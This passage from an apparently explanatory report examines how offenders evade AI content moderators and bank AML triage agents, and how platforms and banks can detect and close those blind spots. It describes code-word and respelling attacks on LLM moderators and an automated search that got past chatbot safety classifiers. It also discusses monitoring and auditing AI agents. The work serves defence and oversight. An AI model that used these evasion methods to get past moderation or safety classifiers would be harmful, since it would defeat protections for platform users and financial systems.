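### Do language models understand the code?

Fillies and colleagues tested how well seven language models handle coded posts. They began with 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o correctly recognised. GPT-4o then identified the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its decision, and a researcher altered up to five of them, one at a time, starting with the most important. Repeating this with seven kinds of alteration, from misspellings to emoji and invented code words, produced 700 sentences. The researchers asked each model whether each sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate test, asked it to restore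 the original words.

The models generally flagged fewer sentences as the researcher altered more words, a trend that was statistically significant in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method. But the method made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of sentences with five simple misspellings, but missed 80% of sentences with four code words.

A serious drawback of the code words was that they obscured the meaning of the sentences. Depending on the model, it took about two to four code words to get half the sentences through, but usually only one to stop the model from recovering the meaning of half of them. (For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 as the number needed to get half through.) Anyone using code words to spread misinformation to strangers would therefore lose much of the audience before getting past the moderator. Letting such sentences through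 was arguably not a mistake, since hardly anyone could decode them and be misinformed.

Platforms have an advantage over banks because a coded post has to get past the moderator and still make sense to its readers, whereas a forged invoice has to fool only the bank.

The advantage shrinks if the readers already know the code. The readers in this study were the language models themselves, which had no shared history, and members of a close community would understand far more. But they would also have to teach the code to newcomers, and a moderator can pose as one.

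More worryingly, with one type of respelling, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast missed half of the sentences once three or four words had changed, even though they could restore the original words in most sentences at every level of respelling tested. They apparently didn't decode the message when asked only for a verdict. A platform could try having its model rewrite each post in plain language before judging it. That would cost more, and the model might read hidden meanings into innocent posts, so the platform would need to test it on both disguised and innocent posts.

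In one respect, the study probably makes evasion look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words most influenced GPT-4o's decisions. It was also small, covered a single topic in English, and used models that are no longer the best available. Meta says its newer systems can adapt to fast-changing code words, slang and emoji. That may be true, but it hasn't published a comparable test.

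No one in the study adapted to the models' answers, either. The closest evidence on repeated attempts is Davies and colleagues' automated search, which targeted classifiers that block dangerous requests to chatbots rather than ones that moderate posts. A moderation test over several rounds would need human writers who see what the model removed, human readers who report what they understood, and a platform that may update its model between rounds.

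Platforms can also rely on evidence that is harder to change than wording. Meta describes an AI system that identified a fake sports shop from its use of a real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address. A scammer can easily reword an ad, but needs the low prices to attract buyers and can't use the real shop's address. After wider testing of the system, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

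### Real researchers with a false employer

Organised groups can do without coded language by publishing material that breaks no rule on its face. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two political influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that combined ChatGPT with older methods. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" under a false identity and recruited people in Latin America to work for it, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The recruits apparently didn't know who ran the centre, and much of what it published seems to have been their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims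 spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention.

A moderator that judges one post at a time would find little wrong with honest research, or with an article that a genuine outlet chose to publish, because the deception is about who is behind it. Reading the text more closely wouldn't reveal that, just as examining one payment more closely wouldn't reveal that the same person controls 200 mule accounts. Platforms need to compare accounts. They also need information from other companies, because the editors saw the pitches, the social networks saw the posts, and OpenAI saw the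 drafts, but none of them saw the whole operation.

Dividing the work among several AI tools also makes a ban less damaging, because an operator who loses one tool has to replace only that part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that operators were increasingly using several AI models. One campaign, probably Russian, had returned after earlier action against it and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

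But each extra tool or employee is another way an operation can be discovered. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this revealed more about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. A launderer who kept his accounts in a chatbot could be discovered in a similar way.

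It is unclear whether either group chose its methods to get past AI moderation. OpenAI says both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, so the operators may have used real staff and real outlets simply because these are more persuasive. The case is evidence that organised groups can do without suspicious-looking posts, but weaker evidence that AI moderation led them to do so. OpenAI can also find only operations that use its products, so it probably misses some of the more careful ones.

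### How long does an evasion last?

Of the videos TikTok removed in spring 2026, it took down 92.7% within 24 hours of posting. This figure leaves out every video that TikTok never caught, such as a coded video that has stayed up for a year.

Other public evidence on how long evasions last is indirect. The first known article by the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so that operation ran for about 15 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a different Iranian network began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025 and that Meta disrupted it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a real audience. That network therefore lasted at most about seven months. Both figures measure whole operations, which may have changed their methods several times.

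For coded language, the most useful measure would be the time from a new code's first appearance until the platform catches most posts that use it. How much that time matters depends on how long users take to adopt the next code. The table shows the share of time that users have a working code, assuming they start looking for a new one as soon as the platform blocks the old one. The numbers of days are invented.

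| | Users need 1 day to adopt a new code | Users need 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Platform needs 14 days to block it | 93% | 58% |
| Platform needs 2 days to block it | 67% | 17% |

A fast platform gains much more against users who are slow to switch. One person can invent a code in a minute, but a large audience needs time to learn it, so public campaigns are probably closer to the right-hand column and small, close-knit groups closer to the left-hand one. A group that keeps a spare code ready, like the booter operator with a spare web address, would hardly be interrupted.

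Once a platform notices new coded language, an update to a shared model can take effect everywhere at once, but faults can spread just as widely. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, although Meta says this lasted only very briefly.

A platform may take longer to notice that users are posting in code than to fix the model that missed it. Viewers can report posts that the software misses, but of the 188 million videos TikTok removed in spring 2026, it removed 99.5% before any user had reported them. Reports preceded fewer than a million removals. Perhaps the software leaves little for viewers to find, or perhaps the people who understand a coded post are mostly the ones who want to see it.

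Meta also looks for what it misses by estimating how much of what people see breaks its rules. On Facebook, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in spring 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta had also said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring these rates, so part of the fall might come from the new method. Changes to human reviewers' training had earlier affected the estimates too, making the rate on Instagram appear to rise.

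If Meta uses AI both to moderate posts and to measure how often people see posts that break the rules, the measurement could miss the same posts that moderation misses. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 views, 100 are of posts that break the rules openly and 50 are of coded posts that the model can't detect. People who know the code would estimate a rate of 0.15%, while the model's estimate would be 0.10%. If everyone who had been breaking the rules openly then switched to the code, the true rate would still be 0.15%, but the model's estimate would fall to zero. Meta could guard against this by having people who know the communities label part of the sample without seeing the model's answers.

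## How can triage be made harder to learn, and what does the law allow?

Banks can also have people check a random sample of the cases their AI agent cleared, which limits how long a blind spot can go unnoticed. Other measures make a blind spot harder for offenders to find or quicker for the bank to fix. Most of these measures burden honest customers or the bank, and the law restricts a few.

### Reviewing a random share of cleared alerts

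Suppose a bank sends a random 5% of the alerts its agent clears to an investigator, who always recognises an illicit scheme. A launderer whose scheme the agent clears has a 95% chance of avoiding review each time he uses it. If he uses it 50 times, the chance that he escapes every time is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. On average the first review comes on the twentieth use, so some money usually gets through before the bank discovers the scheme.

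Investigators miss some of the illicit cases they review. If they recognise only half, roughly as the experts did with the doctor who cashed cheques just under the threshold, an offender's chance of escaping all 50 times rises to 28%.

Sampling even one case from a rare blind spot can take thousands of random reviews. If the blind spot makes up one cleared case in 1,000, a bank needs about 3,000 reviews for a 95% chance of sampling at least one such case, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, the agent clears 8,840, so a 5% sample is 442 reviews, and the bank would need about seven such queues to reach 3,000.

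At $100 each, the 442 reviews cost $44,200. On average they catch one of the agent's 20 misses, which saves $20,000, so random review loses money as a way of catching individual launderers. It is worth the cost if that one case leads the bank to the plausible invoices before others copy them, because the 90 extra misses would cost $1.8 million. If the copying has already happened, the bank is very likely to find it, since the chance that the sample contains none of the 110 misses is below 1%.

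Every kind of cleared alert needs some chance of review, but the odds needn't be equal. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared alerts involve large sums. The bank could review 20% of those and 3% of the rest for about the same cost. A scheme that uses small sums 50 times would then escape 22% of the time, up from 8% with equal odds, but that may be acceptable if the bank catches more schemes that use large sums.

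Investigators should rely on information already in the file where they can, because a launderer can learn from their questions what to change. Chile's fish vendors may have learned in the same way from more frequent inspections, though the evidence for that was weak.

### Finding the true miss rate

Huyut advises banks to sample the alerts a model clears rather than those it escalates. One reason is that all of an agent's misses are among the alerts it cleared, and a random sample of those alerts contains misses in about the same proportion as the full set.

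With a 5% sample, each reviewed case represents 20. If the 442 reviews find one miss, the best estimate is 20 misses in the queue. The bank caught another 180 illicit cases, so the estimated miss rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. But one miss is very little evidence, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 38%. If 3,000 reviews found seven misses, the range would narrow to between about 4% and 19%, provided the offenders hadn't changed their methods in the meantime.

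The estimate also depends on the investigators being right. If they wrongly judged 1% of the harmless cases to be illicit, they would report about four false misses for every real one, so each apparent miss needs a much closer check. The bank can estimate how many illicit cases the investigators overlook by planting invented ones in the sample. If they recognise 30 out of 40, they probably also overlook about a quarter of the real illicit cases that resemble the invented ones.

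### What customs and tax offices give up

An investigator who reviews a random case could have spent the time on one that looked suspicious. Customs and tax offices face the same choice, and studies of both suggest that they lose little by adding some randomness to how they select cases.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, explain why investigating only the most suspicious claims is risky. An insurer finds out whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. If its model rates one kind of fraud as safe, nobody investigates those claims and the insurer never discovers the mistake. In simulations, always picking the most suspicious claims could stop a model from learning the true pattern. Picking claims at random, but giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, let it learn correctly. The simulated fraud never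 changed, so an insurer facing people who adapt has even more reason to investigate some claims that its model rates as safe.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using import records from three African countries. Officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent and could replay several years of trade with fewer inspections. They simulated inspecting 10% of each week's imports. In one version, a model chose only the shipments that looked most fraudulent. In another, a tenth of the inspected shipments (1% of all imports) were picked at random.

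The table shows the extra duty each version collected towards the end of the replay, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| | Targeted only | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% |
| Artificial data | 30.3% | 29.1% |

In country T, trade changed quickly, and the targeted model kept selecting familiar importers. One importer brought in 59 shipments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, and the model never selected any of them. When the researchers reserved some inspections for unfamiliar shipments, one of those inspections caught him, and the targeting part of the system then found his later frauds. Another 1,651 importers followed a similar pattern, and the targeted-only model selected only 74 of the 1,652 for inspection.

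The gains in the other two countries were small, and on the artificial data, which covered only one year, random inspections cost slightly more than they brought in. The best share after 120 weeks was 1% of inspections in country M and 30% in country T, so a bank can't simply copy the 10%.

Kim and colleagues mention that importers might reverse-engineer the model, and designed a version that switches to random checks when the model becomes unreliable. But the importers in the records were used to having nearly everything inspected. The study therefore shows that random checks help a system keep up with changing trade, but it doesn't show that they defeat people who study the system.

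Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS needs to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year for the estimate, and uses the results to train a system that helps choose its other audits. The researchers tested strategies for choosing audits on data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, allowing each strategy 600 audits a year.

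| Strategy | Extra tax found | Average error of the national estimate | Typical spread around that average | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Random, with better odds for higher amounts | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The middle strategy found almost as much money as the first, and the difference is within the margin of error. Each return's chance of selection is known, so the results can be weighted to correct for the uneven odds. A return with a 1% chance counts as 100 returns, and one with a 20% chance counts as five. A bank that reviews large alerts more often would need to make the same correction.

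The 0.4% is an average over 20 repetitions, but any single estimate could easily be 31% too high or too low. The first strategy's biased estimate would therefore often have been closer to the truth. Repeating the exercise averages out the noise but not the bias. For a bank, the bias is the greater worry, because offenders who move into a blind spot increase the bias without appearing in the targeted cases.

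### Checks that no model can waive

Ordinary software can prevent some errors, so a random sample isn't needed to find them. Huyut suggests that a program should compare dates of birth in sanctions alerts and leave only the names to the model. Another program would escalate any alert that the model cleared contrary to its own assessment, as Qwen's model often did.

Huyut didn't test this arrangement, but the published reasons for each miss allow a rough estimate of its effect, assuming the models' other judgments would stay the same.

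| Model | Listed people missed (of 1,097) | Missed with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 11 |

The checks take almost no resources to run and would prevent most of two models' misses. They would help Gemma less because it mainly misjudged names.

A fixed check is also completely predictable. Someone whose forged passport gives a birth date ten years too late would pass the date comparison every time. A fixed check is therefore safest when it can force an escalation but can't clear an alert by itself, and when it relies on something hard to fake. Such checks cause more needless escalations, which a bank can limit by using them only where a miss would be very harmful.

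The regional bank in the HKMA's case studies still runs its old rule-based monitoring alongside its newer models. The HKMA expects such rules to remain as one layer among several.

### Using more than one model

A bank could assign each alert to one of three models at random. If only one of the three clears a certain scheme, the scheme passes a third of the time, and the chance of five passes in a row is about 0.4%. Changing models once a month would be weaker, because the scheme would pass every time during the month that model was in use. Neither arrangement lowers the average miss rate or helps against schemes that all three models miss.

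The bank could instead clear an alert only if all three models would clear it. In Huyut's test, this would have missed at most 17 listed people, and probably fewer because the models erred for different reasons. But it would have escalated everyone whom any model escalated, including between 206 and 299 innocent customers. The simple date rule escalated 298 and missed nobody, so three models could have cost more to run without saving any work.

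Each extra model also needs its own tests and records. Nobody seems to have measured whether varying the models slows down real offenders, so the case for spending on varied models is weaker than the case for spending on random review.

### Slower and less revealing answers

Delaying answers slows down an offender who needs each one to design his next attempt. A search of 20 rounds takes 20 minutes if each answer takes a minute, and 20 weeks if each takes a week. But delay hardly affects an offender who sends all his test payments at once, and honest customers can't wait a week to pay the rent. EU law gives banks only ten seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros.

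Giving vaguer answers is a less burdensome way to make triage harder to learn. When a bank holds a transfer, it could ask every customer for the same three documents instead of naming the one its agent flagged. Honest customers would have to find two more documents, but a launderer would learn less about which document he needs to forge.

The bank could also close a group of suspected mule accounts on the same day, so that the organiser can't tell which account led the bank to the others. Waiting to close them together is risky, though, because more than half of the money that reached the Lloyds mule accounts left within an hour. The bank could block outgoing payments while it waits, but the organiser would notice.

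### Testing the agent and repairing it

In an adversarial test, staff or contractors play the offender over several rounds, much as in the experiments proposed earlier. The HKMA recommends scenario testing once a year. That seems too infrequent on its own, since Chile's fish vendors found several ways around inspectors in a month. A bank could run a short test every month and after each change to the agent.

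If an agent catches all 200 of the testers' cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the agent would miss no more than about 1.5% of similar cases. This proves little about schemes the testers didn't think of, which offenders may use. The bank should also try automated searches, since one got past chatbot classifiers that had withstood human testers. It should guard the results closely, because a list of illicit cases that the agent clears would be very valuable to a launderer.

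Finding a blind spot helps only if the bank fixes it. Suppose offenders use a scheme ten times a week and a reviewer always recognises it.

| Policy | Average uses before discovery | Further uses before repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 5%, repair in 12 weeks | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Review 10%, repair in 12 weeks | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Review 5%, repair in 1 week | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Doubling the reviews prevents ten uses of the scheme, while faster repair prevents 110. Hong Kong's digital bank took up to three months to start using its background screening, which the HKMA's case study describes as fast. Changing an agent's instructions should be quicker, since the bank was introducing a new tool rather than repairing one. Until the repair is made, a temporary rule could escalate every case that resembles the scheme.

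Changing a triage system in a hurry can create new blind spots, and retraining it on the wrong cases can leave existing ones in place. Another bank in the HKMA's case studies sorts new business customers into pass, reject and review, and uses the review cases to improve its system. If those cases were its only feedback, it would learn little about the mules it passes, much like the insurer that never investigates safe-looking claims. The bank also monitors accounts after they open, which should reveal some of these mules. Investigating a random sample of passed applicants would reveal others.

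### Chance in the check, or chance in the verdict

A bank that picks cases at random for an extra check still decides each one on the evidence. It is much harder to defend choosing the outcome itself at random, such as whether to close an account, refuse a payment or remove a post.

Random checks burden people who gave no cause for suspicion. In the tax study, the fully random audits went through returns almost line by line, and more than half found little or nothing. The burden is much lighter at a bank if an investigator reads a file after the payment has gone through and never contacts the customer. The customer still loses some privacy, since another employee sees their affairs.

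Random reviews may also fall unevenly on customers. If the monitoring software raises twice as many alerts on customers with foreign-sounding names, those customers will face about twice as many random reviews of cleared alerts. The bank could draw from all its accounts instead, but it would find almost nothing. With 250 launderers among a million accounts, 442 reviews would have about a one-in-nine chance of including a launderer. Random reviews of cleared alerts can still expose the unfairness by showing whether the extra alerts on those customers turn up any extra crime.

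When a bank uses chance to decide whether to close an account, two customers with identical files can be treated differently, and the one whose account is closed can't point to any mistake in the bank's reasoning. Defenders of random decisions can reply that both customers had the same odds beforehand, and that people accept lotteries for school places. But schools use lotteries because they have too few places, while a bank could usually keep both accounts open or close both.

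A stronger argument for random verdicts is that they can make a screen more accurate by discouraging forgery, as in Braverman and Garg's model. But randomly escalating some well-documented cases also discourages forgery, and an investigator then examines the evidence before anything happens to the customer. Escalation still does harm if it freezes someone's wages for a week, so the bank should normally let the payment go through or review it quickly.

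Assigning files to different models at random can make the outcomes partly random too. If each model's decision is final, a customer may lose an account because of which model reviewed his file.

Random selection shouldn't remove a check that the evidence calls for. A payment firm that bears its own fraud losses can let through a few suspicious payments to learn from them. But a bank that suspects money laundering has a legal duty to report it, even if its system randomly chose to let the customer through.

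### What the law requires of automated decisions

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU's Regulation 2024/1624 will restrict how banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties use automated decisions. According to Huyut's summary, it will require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce checks on a customer. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

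An agent can therefore recommend closing an account, but a person must have a real say in the decision. It is less clear whether the rule covers clearing an alert. A cleared alert usually leaves the customer's account and level of checks as they were, which suggests that it doesn't. But by clearing an alert, the bank may in effect be deciding to keep a launderer as a customer. If the rule does cover clearing, having a person review a random 5% of cleared alerts probably won't satisfy it, because nobody would have looked at the other 95%.

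Putting a person in front of every file doesn't guarantee meaningful intervention either, because busy analysts may approve recommendations they have hardly read. Planted cases would help test for this too. If analysts accept nine out of ten wrong recommendations, the bank would find it hard to argue that they intervene meaningfully.

American federal guidance offers much less on agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring its performance, and looking for weaknesses that several models share. These steps would help find blind spots, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

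The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, so a triage desk that combined a language-model agent with fixed checks could fall entirely outside it. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The gap may be closing. In April, the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. A later framework from the OCC (2026) helps its examiners assess what it calls "Super Intelligence" in banking, including fraud detection, and covers human control, testing, monitoring and levels of risk. The OCC also says such systems can help banks serve customers more consistently, but offenders might exploit that consistency.

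State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Federal agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and the attorneys general want them included.

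### Giving reasons and keeping secrets

EU law forbids banks from tipping off customers about reports, and from revealing that they are analysing, or may analyse, a customer's activity for money laundering. An innocent customer therefore can't correct a mistake in a report he doesn't know about.

The secrecy will sometimes conflict with the new right to an explanation. Article 76(5) exempts suspicious activity reports from that right, but not an account closure that follows one. If a bank closes the café owner's account after reporting him, it could truthfully say that his deposits don't fit the turnover he declared. An honest owner could then produce the lease for his second site, but a launderer would learn to declare a higher turnover next time.

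The explanation that most helps an honest customer, such as a list of the smallest changes that would have altered the decision, often most helps an offender too. A sensible compromise would be to tell the customer the main facts he can dispute, and show the full record, including any thresholds, only to a supervisor or court. Some honest people would still lose out, because they would have to rely on somebody else to spot an error in their case.

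Platforms have to reveal more. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must normally tell the user which rule or law it applied, what facts it relied on, and whether it used automation. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible. Large platforms also can't leave appeals to software alone, so appeals should get some human oversight.

Someone with a hundred accounts can collect an explanation for each. The Act doesn't require explanations for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. This exempts much spam, but not a political campaign that hides who runs it. A platform can still protect itself by explaining what was wrong with a post without describing how it detected the problem. For example, it can say that an advert impersonates a sports shop, but needn't list every sign that gave the advert away.

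These duties apply when a platform restricts something. A platform can review posts at random without telling anyone, as long as it doesn't restrict them. Removing a post because it was randomly selected would be hard to reconcile with the Act, since the platform must give a legal reason or cite its own terms.

### A draw that nobody can predict or rig

Random checks require people to trust that the draw was random. Staff could use "random selection" as a cover for prejudice, and a bribed employee could keep a file out of the sample. But if the bank published its full method, offenders might be able to predict the result.

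The computer scientist Ed Felten described a way around this in 2012, in Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*. In his example, an airport searches 5% of passengers. In the morning, officials choose a secret number and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which keeps the number hidden but prevents them from changing it later. They then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to make the day's key.

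A public formula combines this key with each passenger's name and returns "search" for about 5% of names, in a pattern that looks random. Passengers can't predict the result because they don't know the secret number, and officials can't rig it because they sealed that number before they rolled the dice. In the evening, officials open the envelope, and any passenger can repeat the calculation to check whether the formula selected him. This check doesn't prevent officials from cheating, but it exposes them if they do.

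Readers of the post pointed out that a passenger who wasn't searched could leave, collect a weapon and come back under the same name with the same result. Felten suggested including the time in the calculation or searching everyone who returns on the same day. The formula also needs a unique identifier that the passenger can't choose. The method also works with a secret list of people to search every time, because officials can seal the list too and later prove whether one person was on it without revealing the others.

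A bank could use a simpler version, because it can wait until the end of the day to choose which cleared alerts to review. It would first seal a numbered list of the cleared alerts, so that no employee could add, remove or renumber one afterwards. Then it would take a random number from a public source that it doesn't control and use it in the formula to select alerts. Nobody could know the selection in advance, because the number wouldn't exist yet.

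Unlike the airport, the bank shouldn't let customers check the result. A launderer who could look up his own alerts would learn which of his payments an investigator had seen, and the answer might also tip him off. The bank could instead open the sealed list to its supervisor or an outside auditor, who could confirm that the right files had gone to review, but not that the reviewers had read them properly. A bribed investigator could still clear a file the draw had picked, so the auditor should also plant a few test cases.
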